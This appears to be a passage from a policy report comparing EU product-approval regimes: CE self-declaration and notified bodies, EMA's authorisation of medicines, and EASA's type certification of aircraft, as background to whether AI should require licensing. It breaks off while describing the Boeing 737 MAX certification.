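# Why some high-risk EU sectors use agency authorisation instead of self-declaration, and whether AI should

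## Declaration, certificate or authorisation: how products reach the EU market

Premarket control means the checks a product must pass before anyone may sell or use it. In the European Union, these checks vary widely. The maker of an electric kettle tests the kettle, signs a declaration that it meets EU law and starts selling. A company with a new cancer medicine or a new airliner must wait for a public authority to approve it. Products such as gas boilers and many medical devices fall between these extremes and need a certificate from an outside testing organisation, usually a private one.

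The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, uses the product-safety procedure, so a proposal to license AI would move it from one kind of EU market access to another. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe Europe's product safety regime as the core of the Act. They add that the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task), which legislators drafted later, depart from that framework.

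### From essential requirements to the CE mark

In its first decades, the European Community regulated products by writing the technical detail into legislation. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission's handbook on product law, calls this the Old Approach and attributes it mostly to officials' doubts that companies would be strict enough about health and safety. For measuring instruments, public authorities even issued the certificates themselves. The method was slow, partly because until 1986 every member state had to agree to each law.

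In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), a dispute over a French liqueur that Germany kept off its market, the Court of Justice held that a member state could block goods lawfully sold elsewhere in the Community only if they failed an essential requirement. Common European rules therefore needed to cover only the essentials. But authorities also needed a reason to trust products they had never examined, which the ruling did not provide. On 7 May 1985 the Council of Ministers responded with the New Approach, in which law sets the essential requirements, standards supply the technical detail, and the manufacturer declares that the product conforms.

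Legislators first set the essential requirements for a product. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), the current template for EU product laws, they should express these requirements as results to be achieved. For example, a toy for a toddler must not have parts that the child can swallow or inhale, but the law does not specify a minimum size for those parts.

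Harmonised standards fill that gap. At the Commission's request, one of three private European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) drafts a standard with measurements and test methods. The toy standard specifies a small test cylinder, and a toy for children under three fails if a loose part fits inside. A manufacturer who follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume the product meets the corresponding requirement unless they show otherwise.

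Manufacturers don't have to use the standard, but those who take another technical route must prove that it satisfies the law, which the European Commission notes usually involves an outside body. Toy makers, for example, may declare conformity on their own only if they apply the standards in full. Otherwise, they must submit the toy for examination. So a standard often determines whether anyone outside the company examines the product before sale, as well as what the test is.

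This gives private drafting committees considerable influence, and they are slow. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that a 2025 Commission evaluation criticised both the pace of delivery and the narrow range of people who take part. As a fallback, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". Industry largely opposed a wider power to do so, and the compromise negotiators reached in June 2026 lets the Commission bypass the standards organisations only as a last resort, under a power that lapses after 48 months.

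The manufacturer then compiles a technical file containing the design drawings, risk analysis, list of standards and test results. No one outside the company has to read the file before the product is sold, but the manufacturer must keep it, typically for ten years, and give it to authorities on request. Next, the manufacturer signs a single declaration of conformity, which states that the product meets every EU law that applies to it.

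Last, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product. The European Commission's *The Blue Guide* (2024), a set of training slides, defines the mark as the manufacturer's own declaration that the product conforms, and says only the manufacturer can affix it. Shoppers may mistake the mark for an official seal of approval.

National market surveillance authorities then pick products to check from shops, warehouses and websites. Their checks range from reviewing the paperwork to full laboratory tests, and they can order a dangerous product off the market. The system depends on these checks because nobody independent has to look at a self-declared product before then. Yet few products are checked. By Ashton's figures, authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports, down from 203 in 2022, because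 the number of parcels had risen sharply.

In one such check, a joint operation in spring 2025, authorities looked at toys and small electronic devices on four large online marketplaces. They found that 55% broke some rule, and in laboratory tests 84% proved dangerous. The authorities chose goods they already suspected, so these figures are weak evidence about the average CE-marked product. But they show that a dangerous product can carry a mark and a declaration until somebody tests it. By September 2026, the Commission had drafted a law that included liability for online marketplaces, a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026).

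### The 2008 framework and the notified bodies

The New Approach now operates through the New Legislative Framework (NLF), two acts that Parliament and Council adopted in July 2008. One is a regulation on accreditation and the CE mark, which also covered market surveillance until a separate regulation replaced those provisions. The other, Decision 768/2008, is a set of model clauses that the EU institutions have promised to use when they write product laws. It does not bind companies directly. The European Commission (2025) counts 30 legal acts aligned with the framework.

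The model clauses include a menu of assessment procedures, called modules. At the light end is internal production control, or self-declaration, in which the manufacturer checks its own product and no outside body takes part before sale. At the heavy end, an outside body audits the manufacturer's whole quality system and also examines the design. Legislators choose from the menu for each type of product. The European Parliament and Council told them to match the module to the type of product and the degree of risk, and to avoid modules that would be too burdensome for that risk. The second instruction gives the framework a preference for the lightest procedure that is adequate.

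The outside body in these modules is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. Most are private companies. A national authority first confirms that the candidate is competent and independent, often by relying on accreditation, a technical check by a non-commercial national accreditation body. The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states. According to ERA's *Notification*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, it does this through NANDO, the Commission's online tool, where anyone can look up the full list of notified bodies. Once listed, a body can certify products for the entire EU market.

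The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. A body can refuse a certificate, and the manufacturer can appeal. Manufacturers may not lodge the same application with two bodies at once, which limits shopping around, but they can still compare bodies beforehand on price, speed and reputation. A body competing for customers may go easy on them, though it can lose its designation if it does. How well that threat works depends on the national authority that enforces it. The European Commission itself has doubts, and its reasons for revising the framework included the need to deal better with "inadequate practices of notified bodies".

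That revision was still pending in October 2026, when the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's big testing companies, asked for it to include an EU Product Compliance Agency. The association wants the same standards of application, supervision and enforcement in every member state. Testing companies favour this agency even though they would lose business if public agencies took over certification. Their proposal grows out of the Commission's idea of a European market surveillance agency, and surveillance is a different job from approving products before sale.

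### Five levels of outside control

EU law contains more procedures than those the NLF sets out. The table orders the main ones by how much of the decision is made by someone other than the manufacturer.

| Level | Who examines | Who signs | Who pays | Who can refuse before sale | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-declaration | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, for its own tests | Nobody | Electric kettle |
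| Notified-body certificate | A notified body | The body signs the certificate, the manufacturer the declaration | The manufacturer pays the body | The notified body | Gas boiler |
| Certificate plus public expert review | A notified body; a public expert panel may then review its clinical assessment | As above; the panel signs only an opinion | The manufacturer pays the body; public funds pay the panel | The notified body | Artificial heart valve |
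| Agency opinion, then Commission decision | The European Medicines Agency (EMA) | The European Commission | The applicant pays fees to EMA | The Commission | New cancer medicine |
| Agency certificate | The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | EASA | The applicant pays fees to EASA | EASA | Airliner design |

As the payment column shows, companies bear most of the cost at every level, including the bottom two. Notified bodies and agencies are therefore both funded mainly by industry, but companies can choose only their notified body. A boiler maker can take its business to another notified body next time, whereas an aircraft maker that finds EASA too strict has no second EU agency to try.

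The most important distinction is between the third level and the fourth. At the first three levels, the manufacturer signs the declaration that allows the product onto the market, and any certificate supports that declaration. At the last two, the product may not be sold until a public authority approves it, which is premarket authorisation in the strict sense. The expert review of high-risk devices does not meet this definition, because the panel only advises and the notified body decides.

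A notified body checks a new train against EU technical rules, as it would check a boiler. A public authority then authorises the vehicle based on that check and other evidence, so trains do not fit neatly into any row of the table. ERA is the authority for trains that will cross borders.

### No sector "left" self-declaration

The common account of why some EU sectors require agency approval is wrong in almost every detail. In that account, Europe let manufacturers declare their own products safe, this proved too risky in a few sectors, and those sectors moved to agency approval. If that were the history, AI might simply be the next sector to move.

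Medicines were never under the New Approach. European law has required them to be authorised since 1965, twenty years before the New Approach began. The 2008 template, *Decision 768/2008/EC on a common framework for the marketing of products*, left that requirement in place. Its preamble lists medicines, food, chemicals and several other fields as areas where "specific, comprehensive legal systems" already existed. Aircraft also have a separate history. National aviation authorities certified designs long before EASA took over the task in 2003. The laws listed in the Commission's Blue Guide cover drones but not airliners.

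Medical devices, by contrast, joined the New Approach in the 1990s, under directives of 1990 and 1993, and have stayed. The same recitals put them among the products that need "specific adaptation" of the common rules, a much weaker exception than the one for medicines. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 tightened the procedure through the expert panels and stricter demands for clinical evidence, but kept notified bodies at its centre. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the rules and keep notified bodies in that role. The Commission counted 51 bodies designated under the 2017 regulation, after a period when there were so few that certification became a bottleneck. The reform was still a proposal when RAPS's *Convergence* (2026) reported on a conference panel about it.

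Rail comes closest to the common account, since an EU authority, the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), gained the power to authorise vehicles. But national authorities had authorised trains before then, so ERA's new power did not replace self-declaration. Notified bodies kept their role after the change.

The clearest change of method in this history is from public certificates towards the New Approach. Authorities once issued the certificates for measuring instruments themselves, but these products now appear in the Blue Guide's list beside toys and lifts. The European Parliament and Council's template also leaves room for a sector to move in the opposite direction, since it allows public authorities, manufacturers or notified bodies to carry out an assessment, as each law decides. However, the history includes no case of a sector that tried self-declaration, found it inadequate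 and replaced it with an agency's approval. The nearest precedents for AI are devices and trains, where legislators added a public step on top of an existing certificate.

### Approving a product and licensing a company

"Licence" can refer to two different decisions in this debate. An authority may approve a product, such as a medicine or an aircraft design, or it may permit a company to carry on an activity. Several sectors require both. A medicine needs a marketing authorisation, and the factory that makes it needs a manufacturing authorisation, which a national authority grants after an inspection. EASA issues a type certificate for an aircraft design and separately approves the organisation that designs it. A railway vehicle needs an authorisation, and the company that runs it needs a safety certificate. Banking generally requires only permission for the activity, since a bank needs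 a licence to operate but can launch most new products without prior approval.

The NLF has no general company licence, so anyone may set up a business making kettles, for example. The closest equivalent is a quality-assurance module, in which a notified body audits how a manufacturer designs, builds and tests its products, and issues a certificate that covers the products made under that system. Where outside assessment is compulsory, legislators are supposed to consider the manufacturer's need to choose between this module and certification of the product itself, so a firm without an approved quality system is not necessarily barred from the market.

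Product approval and company licensing also apply at different stages. Product approval covers sale or use, so a company that never sells the product, or has not sold it yet, may have nothing to apply for. A company licence can cover earlier work, such as development and testing, and an authority that withdraws it can stop the activity altogether. But it may let the company release new products without a separate review of each one. For AI, product approval would mean a decision on each model before release, while a company licence could mean requiring permission to train very capable models.

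## Medicines: assessment by an agency, decision by the Commission

Before a company can sell a new cancer medicine in the EU, it must persuade a committee of public regulators that the benefits outweigh the risks. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) organises the assessment, and the Commission then grants or refuses a marketing authorisation valid in every member state. In 2025 the procedure took 421 days on average, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*.

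Thirty years before EMA opened, European governments agreed that medicines need approval from a public authority. Most legal changes since then have concerned which authority gives it.

### From thalidomide to a European agency

In October 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for nausea in pregnancy. Pharmacies supplied it without a prescription, and West German law did not require the company to prove to any authority that the drug was safe. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to a rise in birth defects. By then it had harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. Many had severely shortened limbs, and many died in infancy.

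Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States, where a new drug already needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was initially concerned about thin safety evidence and reports of nerve damage, and she kept asking the applicant for better data. Because the company had to convince her that the drug was safe, she could keep it off the market without foreseeing the birth defects.

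The six countries of the European Economic Community responded with Directive 65/65/EEC of January 1965, which banned the sale of any branded medicine without an authorisation from a national authority. The authority had to refuse if the medicine was harmful in normal use, if its composition was not as declared, or if the company had not adequately shown that it worked. It had 120 days to decide, plus 90 more in exceptional cases. But each country still decided for itself, so a company had to apply separately in each one and could get different decisions on the same evidence.

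Two directives of May 1975 were meant to bring those answers closer together. They set common rules for testing medicines and created a shared scientific committee of national regulators, the Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products. A company with an authorisation in one country could ask at least five others to accept it, and the committee gave a non-binding opinion if they objected. National authorities objected to almost every application, and companies made little use of the procedure.

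Biotechnology made the problem more pressing. Few national authorities had specialists who could assess proteins from genetically modified bacteria, for example. From July 1987 they had to consult the committee before deciding on a biotechnology medicine, so they all examined the same application at the same time. Each authority could still ignore the committee's advice.

Regulation 2309/93, which the Council adopted in July 1993, took that freedom away. It created the agency, which started work in London in early 1995, and made the committee's opinion the basis for a single decision that applied across the Community. The committee is now called the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP). *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (European Parliament and Council, 2004) replaced the 1993 law and extended the compulsory central route. From November 2005 the route covered rare-disease medicines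 and new active substances for cancer, HIV/AIDS, diabetes and neurodegenerative disease, and from May 2008 it also covered new active substances for autoimmune and viral diseases.

Companies must use the central route for biotechnology medicines, gene and cell therapies, rare-disease medicines and new active substances for certain listed diseases. They may choose it for other innovative products. National authorities handle most generics and older medicines, and so authorise the large majority of products on pharmacy shelves. The final compromise text of the coming reform, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), would make the central route compulsory for any medicine with a new active substance, whatever the disease.

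### One application, from first advice to decision

Public control starts years before a company applies to market a medicine, because the company needs permission from the member states concerned to test it on people. Member states have authorised more than 10,600 clinical trials through the EU's common portal since 2022, according to EMA. Developers can ask the agency how to design their studies, and 647 such requests were made in 2025. This advice matters because nobody can repair a badly designed trial once it is over. EMA also advises companies to meet the agency and the lead assessors about seven months before applying, to settle procedural questions.

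Two members of the CHMP, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, lead the assessment. EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* explains that each works with a separate team and that the teams write their reports independently. Other committee members then check whether the reasoning in both reports is sound. Meanwhile, two members of EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), examine the company's risk management plan, which describes how it will limit the known risks and study the uncertain ones after approval. The rapporteurs can also recommend that inspectors from national agencies visit the factory or a trial site.

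By day 120 the committee merges this work into one report and sends the company a list of questions. The clock then stops, usually for three months, while the company prepares its answers. When it restarts, the rapporteurs assess the answers and both committees comment again. By day 180 the CHMP usually has a list of outstanding issues, and the clock stops again for about a month. If major objections remain, the company may have to defend its application in person. The committee can also consult outside doctors and patients, typically about how the medicine would work in practice.

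The CHMP must give its opinion by day 210. It usually reaches consensus. When it doesn't, the majority view becomes the opinion, and EMA publishes the dissenting members' names and views.

A company that disagrees has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. The committee appoints two new rapporteurs, who consider only the points the company contests and the data available the first time. The re-examination takes up to 60 more counted days.

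The opinion then goes to the Commission, which has 67 days to decide. It submits a draft decision to a committee of member state representatives. If the draft departs from EMA's opinion, the Commission must explain why in detail. The Commission almost always follows the opinion, but it makes the final decision itself because EU law limits an agency's discretion.

The table applies the usual pauses to an imaginary application whose clock starts on 1 January 2025.

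| Step | Counted day | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clock starts | 0 | 1 January 2025 |
| CHMP sends its questions, clock stops | 120 | 1 May 2025 |
| Company answers, clock restarts | 120 | 1 August 2025 |
| CHMP lists outstanding issues, clock stops | 180 | 30 September 2025 |
| Company answers, clock restarts | 180 | 30 October 2025 |
| CHMP gives its opinion | 210 | 29 November 2025 |
| Commission's deadline | not counted | 4 February 2026 |

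The company can wait up to 399 days, and the 210-day limit covers just over half of that time. In 2025 the clock was stopped for an average of 159 days, which was an improvement, according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026). In 2022 the average application spent more time with the clock stopped than under assessment, according to Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines*.

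Companies cause part of this delay. According to Citeline's *EMA Says No To Extending Clock-Stops For Immature Marketing Applications*, some apply with very early trial results and then ask for a longer pause to add later ones, a practice the agency has tried to stop. Companies risk little by applying early if the assessment can pause until the missing data arrive.

A medicine of major public health interest can get an accelerated assessment, which has a limit of 150 days. EMA reports that in 2025 the accelerated procedure took an average of 209 days from start to authorisation, about half the usual time. Only three of the medicines recommended that year went through it.

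### What the committee judges

The committee examines a medicine's quality, safety and efficacy. Quality means that each batch contains what the company says it does, and that the factory can make the medicine consistently. Safety concerns the harm the medicine may do. Efficacy means that it works against the stated disease in the stated patients. The committee then weighs the expected benefits against the risks, so it can accept a side effect in a treatment for a fatal cancer that it would reject in one for headaches.

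Medicines have detailed standards, above all for manufacturing and the conduct of trials, but no standard can fix in advance how much extra survival justifies how much liver damage. Somebody has to make that judgement for each medicine. Checking a toy's loose parts requires no such judgement, because they either fit inside the test cylinder or don't.

The main evidence on efficacy comes from controlled trials, in which one group of patients takes the new medicine and another takes a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an existing treatment. Researchers normally assign patients to the groups at random, so that the groups are alike in age, severity of illness and anything else that might affect the result. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is taking what. Any large difference between the groups is then probably due to the medicine. Under EU rules, trials should generally be controlled,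 but the committee accepts other designs in some cases, such as when a disease is very rare.

Weighing a medicine's benefits against its risks can be hard even after a good trial, as it was for the Alzheimer's medicine lecanemab, sold as Leqembi. About 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's took part in the main study. After 18 months, patients on placebo had worsened by 1.66 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, and patients on lecanemab by 1.21. The effect was real but small, and the medicine caused swelling or bleeding in some patients' brains.

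EMA accepted the application in January 2023. In July 2024 the CHMP recommended refusal because it judged that the benefit did not outweigh the risks. The company appealed, and in November 2024 the committee recommended authorisation, but only for patients with at most one copy of ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of brain bleeding. The Commission then sent the opinion back with a question about newer safety information. The committee confirmed its view, and the Commission authorised the medicine in April 2025, 27 months after EMA accepted the application. The final decision rested on the same trial as the refusal, but covered a narrower group of patients, for whom the committee judged that the benefit outweighed the risks.

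By law, the Commission must refuse to authorise a medicine if its balance of benefit and risk is unfavourable, or if the company has not properly or sufficiently demonstrated its quality, safety or efficacy. The Council of the European Union's text keeps both grounds. The committee therefore does not have to prove that a medicine is dangerous, whereas for a self-declared product the burden of proof is mostly on the authorities.

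EMA depends heavily on the applicant's evidence. The company pays for the trials, runs them and analyses the results, and the assessors mostly work from those analyses. The agency has been running a pilot in which it examines the raw trial data itself. The committee can already have an official laboratory test the product, and under the reform text it may consider evidence that did not come from the applicant.

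### Approval on incomplete data

The Commission can grant a conditional marketing authorisation when waiting for a complete set of trials would harm patients more than it would protect them. The medicine must meet an unmet medical need, and its benefit-risk balance must look favourable on the data so far. The company must be likely to supply the missing data later, and the benefit of having the medicine immediately must outweigh the risk of not yet having those data. The authorisation is valid for one year and can be renewed, and the company has to complete specific studies. The Commission can convert it into a standard authorisation once those studies are complete.

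EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* lists eight recommendations for conditional authorisation that year, including Duvyzat for a fatal muscle-wasting disease and Rezdiffra for a serious liver disease. Two more medicines gained approval under "exceptional circumstances", a separate route for cases where complete data will never exist because there are too few patients or collecting the data would be unethical. The two routes account for about one in ten of the 104 medicines EMA recommended in 2025.

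The best-known conditional authorisation is probably the one for the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine against Covid-19, which the Commission granted on 21 December 2020, three weeks after the formal application. The decision was quick because EMA had assessed results as they came in during the preceding months. The companies had still run a controlled trial with more than 40,000 participants.

Blenrep, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, received a conditional authorisation in August 2020 based on a study that did not compare it with any other treatment. The follow-up trial compared it with an existing treatment and failed to show that Blenrep held the cancer back longer. In 2023 the CHMP recommended that the authorisation should lapse, and it lapsed in early 2024. In 2025 EMA recommended Blenrep again, this time in combination with other drugs and based on new controlled trials.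 The condition on the first authorisation worked in that the failed trial ended the approval, but by then doctors had been prescribing the medicine for more than three years without good evidence that it was better than the alternative.

### After approval

Even a large trial can miss rare side effects. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the medicine to 3,000 people has about a one-in-four chance of including at least one case. Authorities therefore keep collecting evidence after approval. In 2025 they received over 1.7 million reports of suspected side effects through EudraVigilance, the EU's database, according to EMA.

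Most of these reports lead to no action, and many describe something the medicine did not cause. EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential warning signals in 2025, and the PRAC assessed 60 confirmed ones in depth. Of those, 26 led to a change in the information for doctors and patients. For example, semaglutide, a widely used diabetes and weight-loss drug, now carries a warning about a very rare eye condition that can damage sight.

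After authorisation, companies must submit regular reports that reassess the medicine's benefits and risks. EMA can also demand further safety or efficacy studies, which the Commission then makes a condition of the authorisation. Authorisation does not change a company's civil or criminal liability under national law.

The Commission can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation. In September 2024 the CHMP recommended suspending Oxbryta, a medicine for sickle cell disease that had passed the full premarket assessment a few years earlier. In 2025, after a full review, it advised keeping the suspension. EMA reports that recent trials had found more sudden pain episodes and more deaths among patients who took the medicine. Medicines are monitored after approval because premarket assessment makes such mistakes less likely but cannot rule them out.

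### Workload, fees and staff

EMA recommended 77 medicines for approval in 2023, 114 in 2024 and 104 in 2025, according to The Pharma Letter's *Decline in number of EU meds recommended for approval in 2025* (2026). Only 38 of the 2025 medicines contained an active substance new to the EU. Many of the rest were generics or biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines.

The CHMP gave negative opinions on seven medicines in 2025, including treatments for Alzheimer's disease, Huntington's disease and childhood short-sightedness. One of the seven, Rezurock, received a positive opinion on re-examination in January 2026. Companies withdrew another 20 applications before the committee gave an opinion, mostly because their data were insufficient. Of the 131 applications that received an opinion or were withdrawn, about 79% received a positive opinion, 5% received a negative one and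 15% were withdrawn.

The authorisation requirement keeps more medicines off the market than the number of refusals shows. Almost four in five applications succeed, but companies know that they will face the committee and abandon most weak candidates long before they apply. Roughly nine in ten medicines that enter human trials never reach the market, although commercial reasons and scientific failure would have stopped many of them anyway.

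EMA had a budget of about €600 million in 2025. According to its annual activity report, 91.4% of its income came from evaluating medicines and related work, mostly through industry fees, and 8.3% came from the EU budget. A new fee regulation became fully operational in January 2025. The agency has roughly 900 staff, but national authorities do much of the scientific assessment. Their experts serve as rapporteurs, and the agency pays the authorities for this work out of the fees.

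The fees give companies little leverage over EMA, since companies cannot take a compulsory application elsewhere. The supply of experts is a subtler problem, because few people specialise in rare diseases or very new technologies, and many of these specialists do research on the medicines under review. The Council of the European Union's reform text lets them submit observations in some cases but keeps them out of the committee's discussions and decisions.

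### The reform of 2026

EU governments adopted a large reform of medicines law in September 2026 (The Brussels Times, *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions*, 2026). Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November. The two acts, Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649, appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December and enter into force on 23 December, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a statement from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. Most provisions apply only from December 2028, so the 210-day timetable will remain in use until then.

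After that, EMA will have 180 days for a standard assessment. It will also have two scientific committees for human medicines, the CHMP and the PRAC, instead of the current five. EMA expects this simpler structure to make the shorter deadline possible. At present, a gene therapy for a rare childhood disease can involve all five committees, because there are separate ones for advanced therapies, rare diseases and children's medicines. The agency plans to keep that specialist knowledge available to the two remaining committees in other ways. EPTRI still lists preserving permanent paediatric expertise within EMA as a remaining challenge.

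The shorter deadline will save little time, because 30 days is only about 7% of the 421-day average and the clock will still stop whenever the company has to answer questions. Another change, in the Council of the European Union's compromise text, may matter more. It would let the CHMP act within the first 90 days if it finds that the data are too poor or too immature to assess. The CHMP would list the deficiencies and EMA would set the company a time limit. If the company missed it, the application would count as withdrawn. That would make it harder for a company to apply early and finish its evidence while the clock is stopped.

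The same text makes a standard authorisation valid indefinitely from the start, unless safety concerns lead the Commission to limit it to five years. At present every company must apply for renewal after the first five years.

A few provisions apply as soon as the reform enters into force, including new duties to prevent shortages, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026). Another of these provisions covers regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for developing and authorising innovative products that the ordinary rules would not allow.

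## Aircraft: certification by EASA

An airliner design needs a type certificate, which is an authority's finding that the design meets the applicable safety requirements. EASA examines the design and issues the certificate itself, without the Commission decision that a medicine needs. It approves the company's design organisation and then decides how much of that organisation's work to verify, rather than checking all of the evidence.

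### From national certificates to a European agency

Public approval of aircraft is older than the EU. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, requires aircraft flying between countries to have a certificate of airworthiness issued or accepted by the country of registration. Other countries must recognise the certificate if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as the convention's minimum standards. The country responsible for the design must also tell the others about defects that need correcting. European governments had taken on these duties well before the Community made its first product laws, and letting manufacturers declare their own airliners airworthy would have been hard to reconcile with them.

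The convention left each country to write its own detailed requirements. This arrangement became awkward around 1970, when companies from several European countries were building aircraft together. National authorities began to write common codes through a body later called the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA). Experts from the authorities examined new designs as a team and recommended that every member certify them. But the JAA had no legal powers, so each authority still issued its own certificate and could add its own conditions. The medicines committee of 1975 had much the same weakness.

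Regulation 1592/2002 created EASA, which opened in September 2003 and took over design certification from the member states. The current law is Regulation 2018/1139. Member states remain the parties to the Chicago Convention, but EASA carries out their design-related duties for them. National authorities still register individual aircraft and issue each one's certificate of airworthiness.

### Type certification, step by step

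The procedure is in Part 21, an annex to Regulation 748/2012. According to EASA's *21.A.11 Scope*, which reproduces the rules on applications, a company must submit a certification programme that describes the design and its intended use. In the programme, the company also proposes which requirements should apply, how it will show that it meets them, and how much of that work EASA should check.

An application to certify a large aeroplane is valid for five years, and an application for most other products is valid for three. A product normally has to meet the requirements in force on the day of the application, so without a time limit a company could apply early and keep old requirements indefinitely. If the application expires, the company has to reapply or ask for an extension, and either may bring in newer requirements.

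EASA then sets the certification basis, the requirements that this design must meet. Most come from the agency's published certification specifications. Those for large aeroplanes, for example, require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe and that any combination of failures that could cause one is extremely improbable. Engineers usually take "extremely improbable" to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours.

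EASA's certification specifications serve the same purpose for aircraft as harmonised standards do for toys, but EASA writes them itself. An applicant may propose another way to reach the same level of safety, and EASA decides whether to accept it.

Certification specifications cover aircraft that engineers already know how to build. If a design has novel or unusual features or an unconventional use, or if experience has revealed a new danger, EASA must write special conditions. Under EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, these must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing specifications. Airbus's A321XLR, for instance, has a large fuel tank in the fuselage behind the wing, so EASA wrote a special condition on protecting the passengers above it from a fire outside the aircraft after a crash. Special conditions let an agency regulate a new technology before a general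 standard exists, which is harder under the New Approach.

The company and EASA also agree on what kind of evidence will show that the aircraft meets each requirement (the "means of compliance"). EASA lists ten kinds, including simple statements, calculations, laboratory tests, simulation and flight tests. The evidence for an airliner takes years to produce. Engineers bend the wings of a test airframe with one and a half times the highest load expected in service. Five A350 test aircraft flew more than 2,600 hours before EASA certified the type in 2014.

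When the work is complete, the company signs a declaration of compliance, as a kettle manufacturer does. This completes the company's case, but slides from EASA (2012) show that the agency's final report and the certificate come afterwards. The slides also quote the company's duty to let EASA review any report, make any inspection and witness any test needed to check the declaration.

A type certificate has no expiry date, but companies keep changing their designs. A minor change has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and an approved design organisation can usually approve it without asking EASA. Major changes generally need EASA's approval. Under the changed product rule, a significant change must meet current requirements unless these would be impractical or add little to safety. A manufacturer can therefore modernise an old type for decades without bringing every part of it up to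 date.

The certificate holder must also report dangerous defects and propose a remedy, which EASA can make compulsory through an airworthiness directive. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down in flight, injuring several people. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer, and on 28 November EASA ordered airlines to fix the affected aircraft before their next normal flight. The problem affected about 6,000 aircraft worldwide, and for most of them the remedy was to return to an earlier software version. EASA had certified the type, but a software version with a serious flaw was in service across much of the fleet.

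### How EASA decides what to check

An applicant for a type certificate normally needs a design organisation approval, which EASA grants to companies with the staff, procedures and internal controls to design aircraft safely. The company must have engineers who verify compliance independently of the colleagues who produced the design. EASA audits the organisation afterwards and can limit or withdraw its approval. Some lighter aircraft qualify for simpler arrangements. For the smallest category, EASA's acceptance of the certification programme is enough.

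The approval is a company licence, as distinct from a product approval (see section 1). In aviation the two work together, because EASA's confidence in the company affects how closely it examines the product. EASA calls the extent of this examination its "level of involvement".

The company first divides the certification programme into groups of related tests and documents, each small enough to assess on its own. For each group, EASA estimates how likely the design is to break a requirement without anyone noticing. EASA bases this estimate on whether the work is novel or complex and how well the design organisation has performed. A technology that one manufacturer has used for years still counts as novel for a competitor trying it for the first time.

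The agency then assesses how severe the consequences could be. It generally treats the group as critical if a failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, or if the design appreciably affects the crew's displays, controls, alerts or procedures. It combines likelihood and severity to assign the group to one of four risk classes.

Suppose a company develops software that pushes an airliner's nose down when the wing is close to stalling, which means losing lift because it meets the airflow at too steep an angle. The function needs a sensor to measure that angle, a computer to calculate when to push the nose down, and a motor to move the tail surface. The table applies EASA's criteria to four versions of this case.

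| The function | Company's performance | Likelihood of a missed problem | Effect of a problem | Risk class | What EASA typically checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel and complex | High | Medium | Critical | 3 | A large amount of data and some tests |
| Novel and complex | Medium, low or unknown | High | Critical | 4 | A large amount of data, many tests and the detailed interpretation of results |
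| Novel and complex | High | Medium | Non-critical | 2 | A small part of the data and few or no tests |
| Neither novel nor complex | High | Very low | Critical | 1 | None of the evidence for this group |

The last row may be surprising, since a fault in the software could still crash the aircraft. EASA reasons that an experienced company doing familiar work rarely gets it wrong, and that EASA's specialists should spend their time elsewhere. The agency can still sample such files during audits, and it may review any data whatever the risk class.

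The weakness is that the company proposes the classification, and EASA makes the final decision largely from the company's description of the design. If the company presents a new function as a small extension of an old one, or underestimates the effects of a failure, EASA may review less of the evidence that would show the mistake.

EASA (2024) has tried to make these judgements more consistent by issuing a 71-page memorandum with extra criteria for individual technical fields. It released a further revision for comment in January 2026. More detailed criteria make it harder to misclassify a design by accident, but they do not give EASA an independent description of the design.

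### The Boeing 737 MAX

The United States has a similar system, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how it can fail. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor activated software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

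Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, after delegating much of the work to Boeing. Under the American system, the FAA authorises a unit of the manufacturer's employees to make some findings of compliance on its behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

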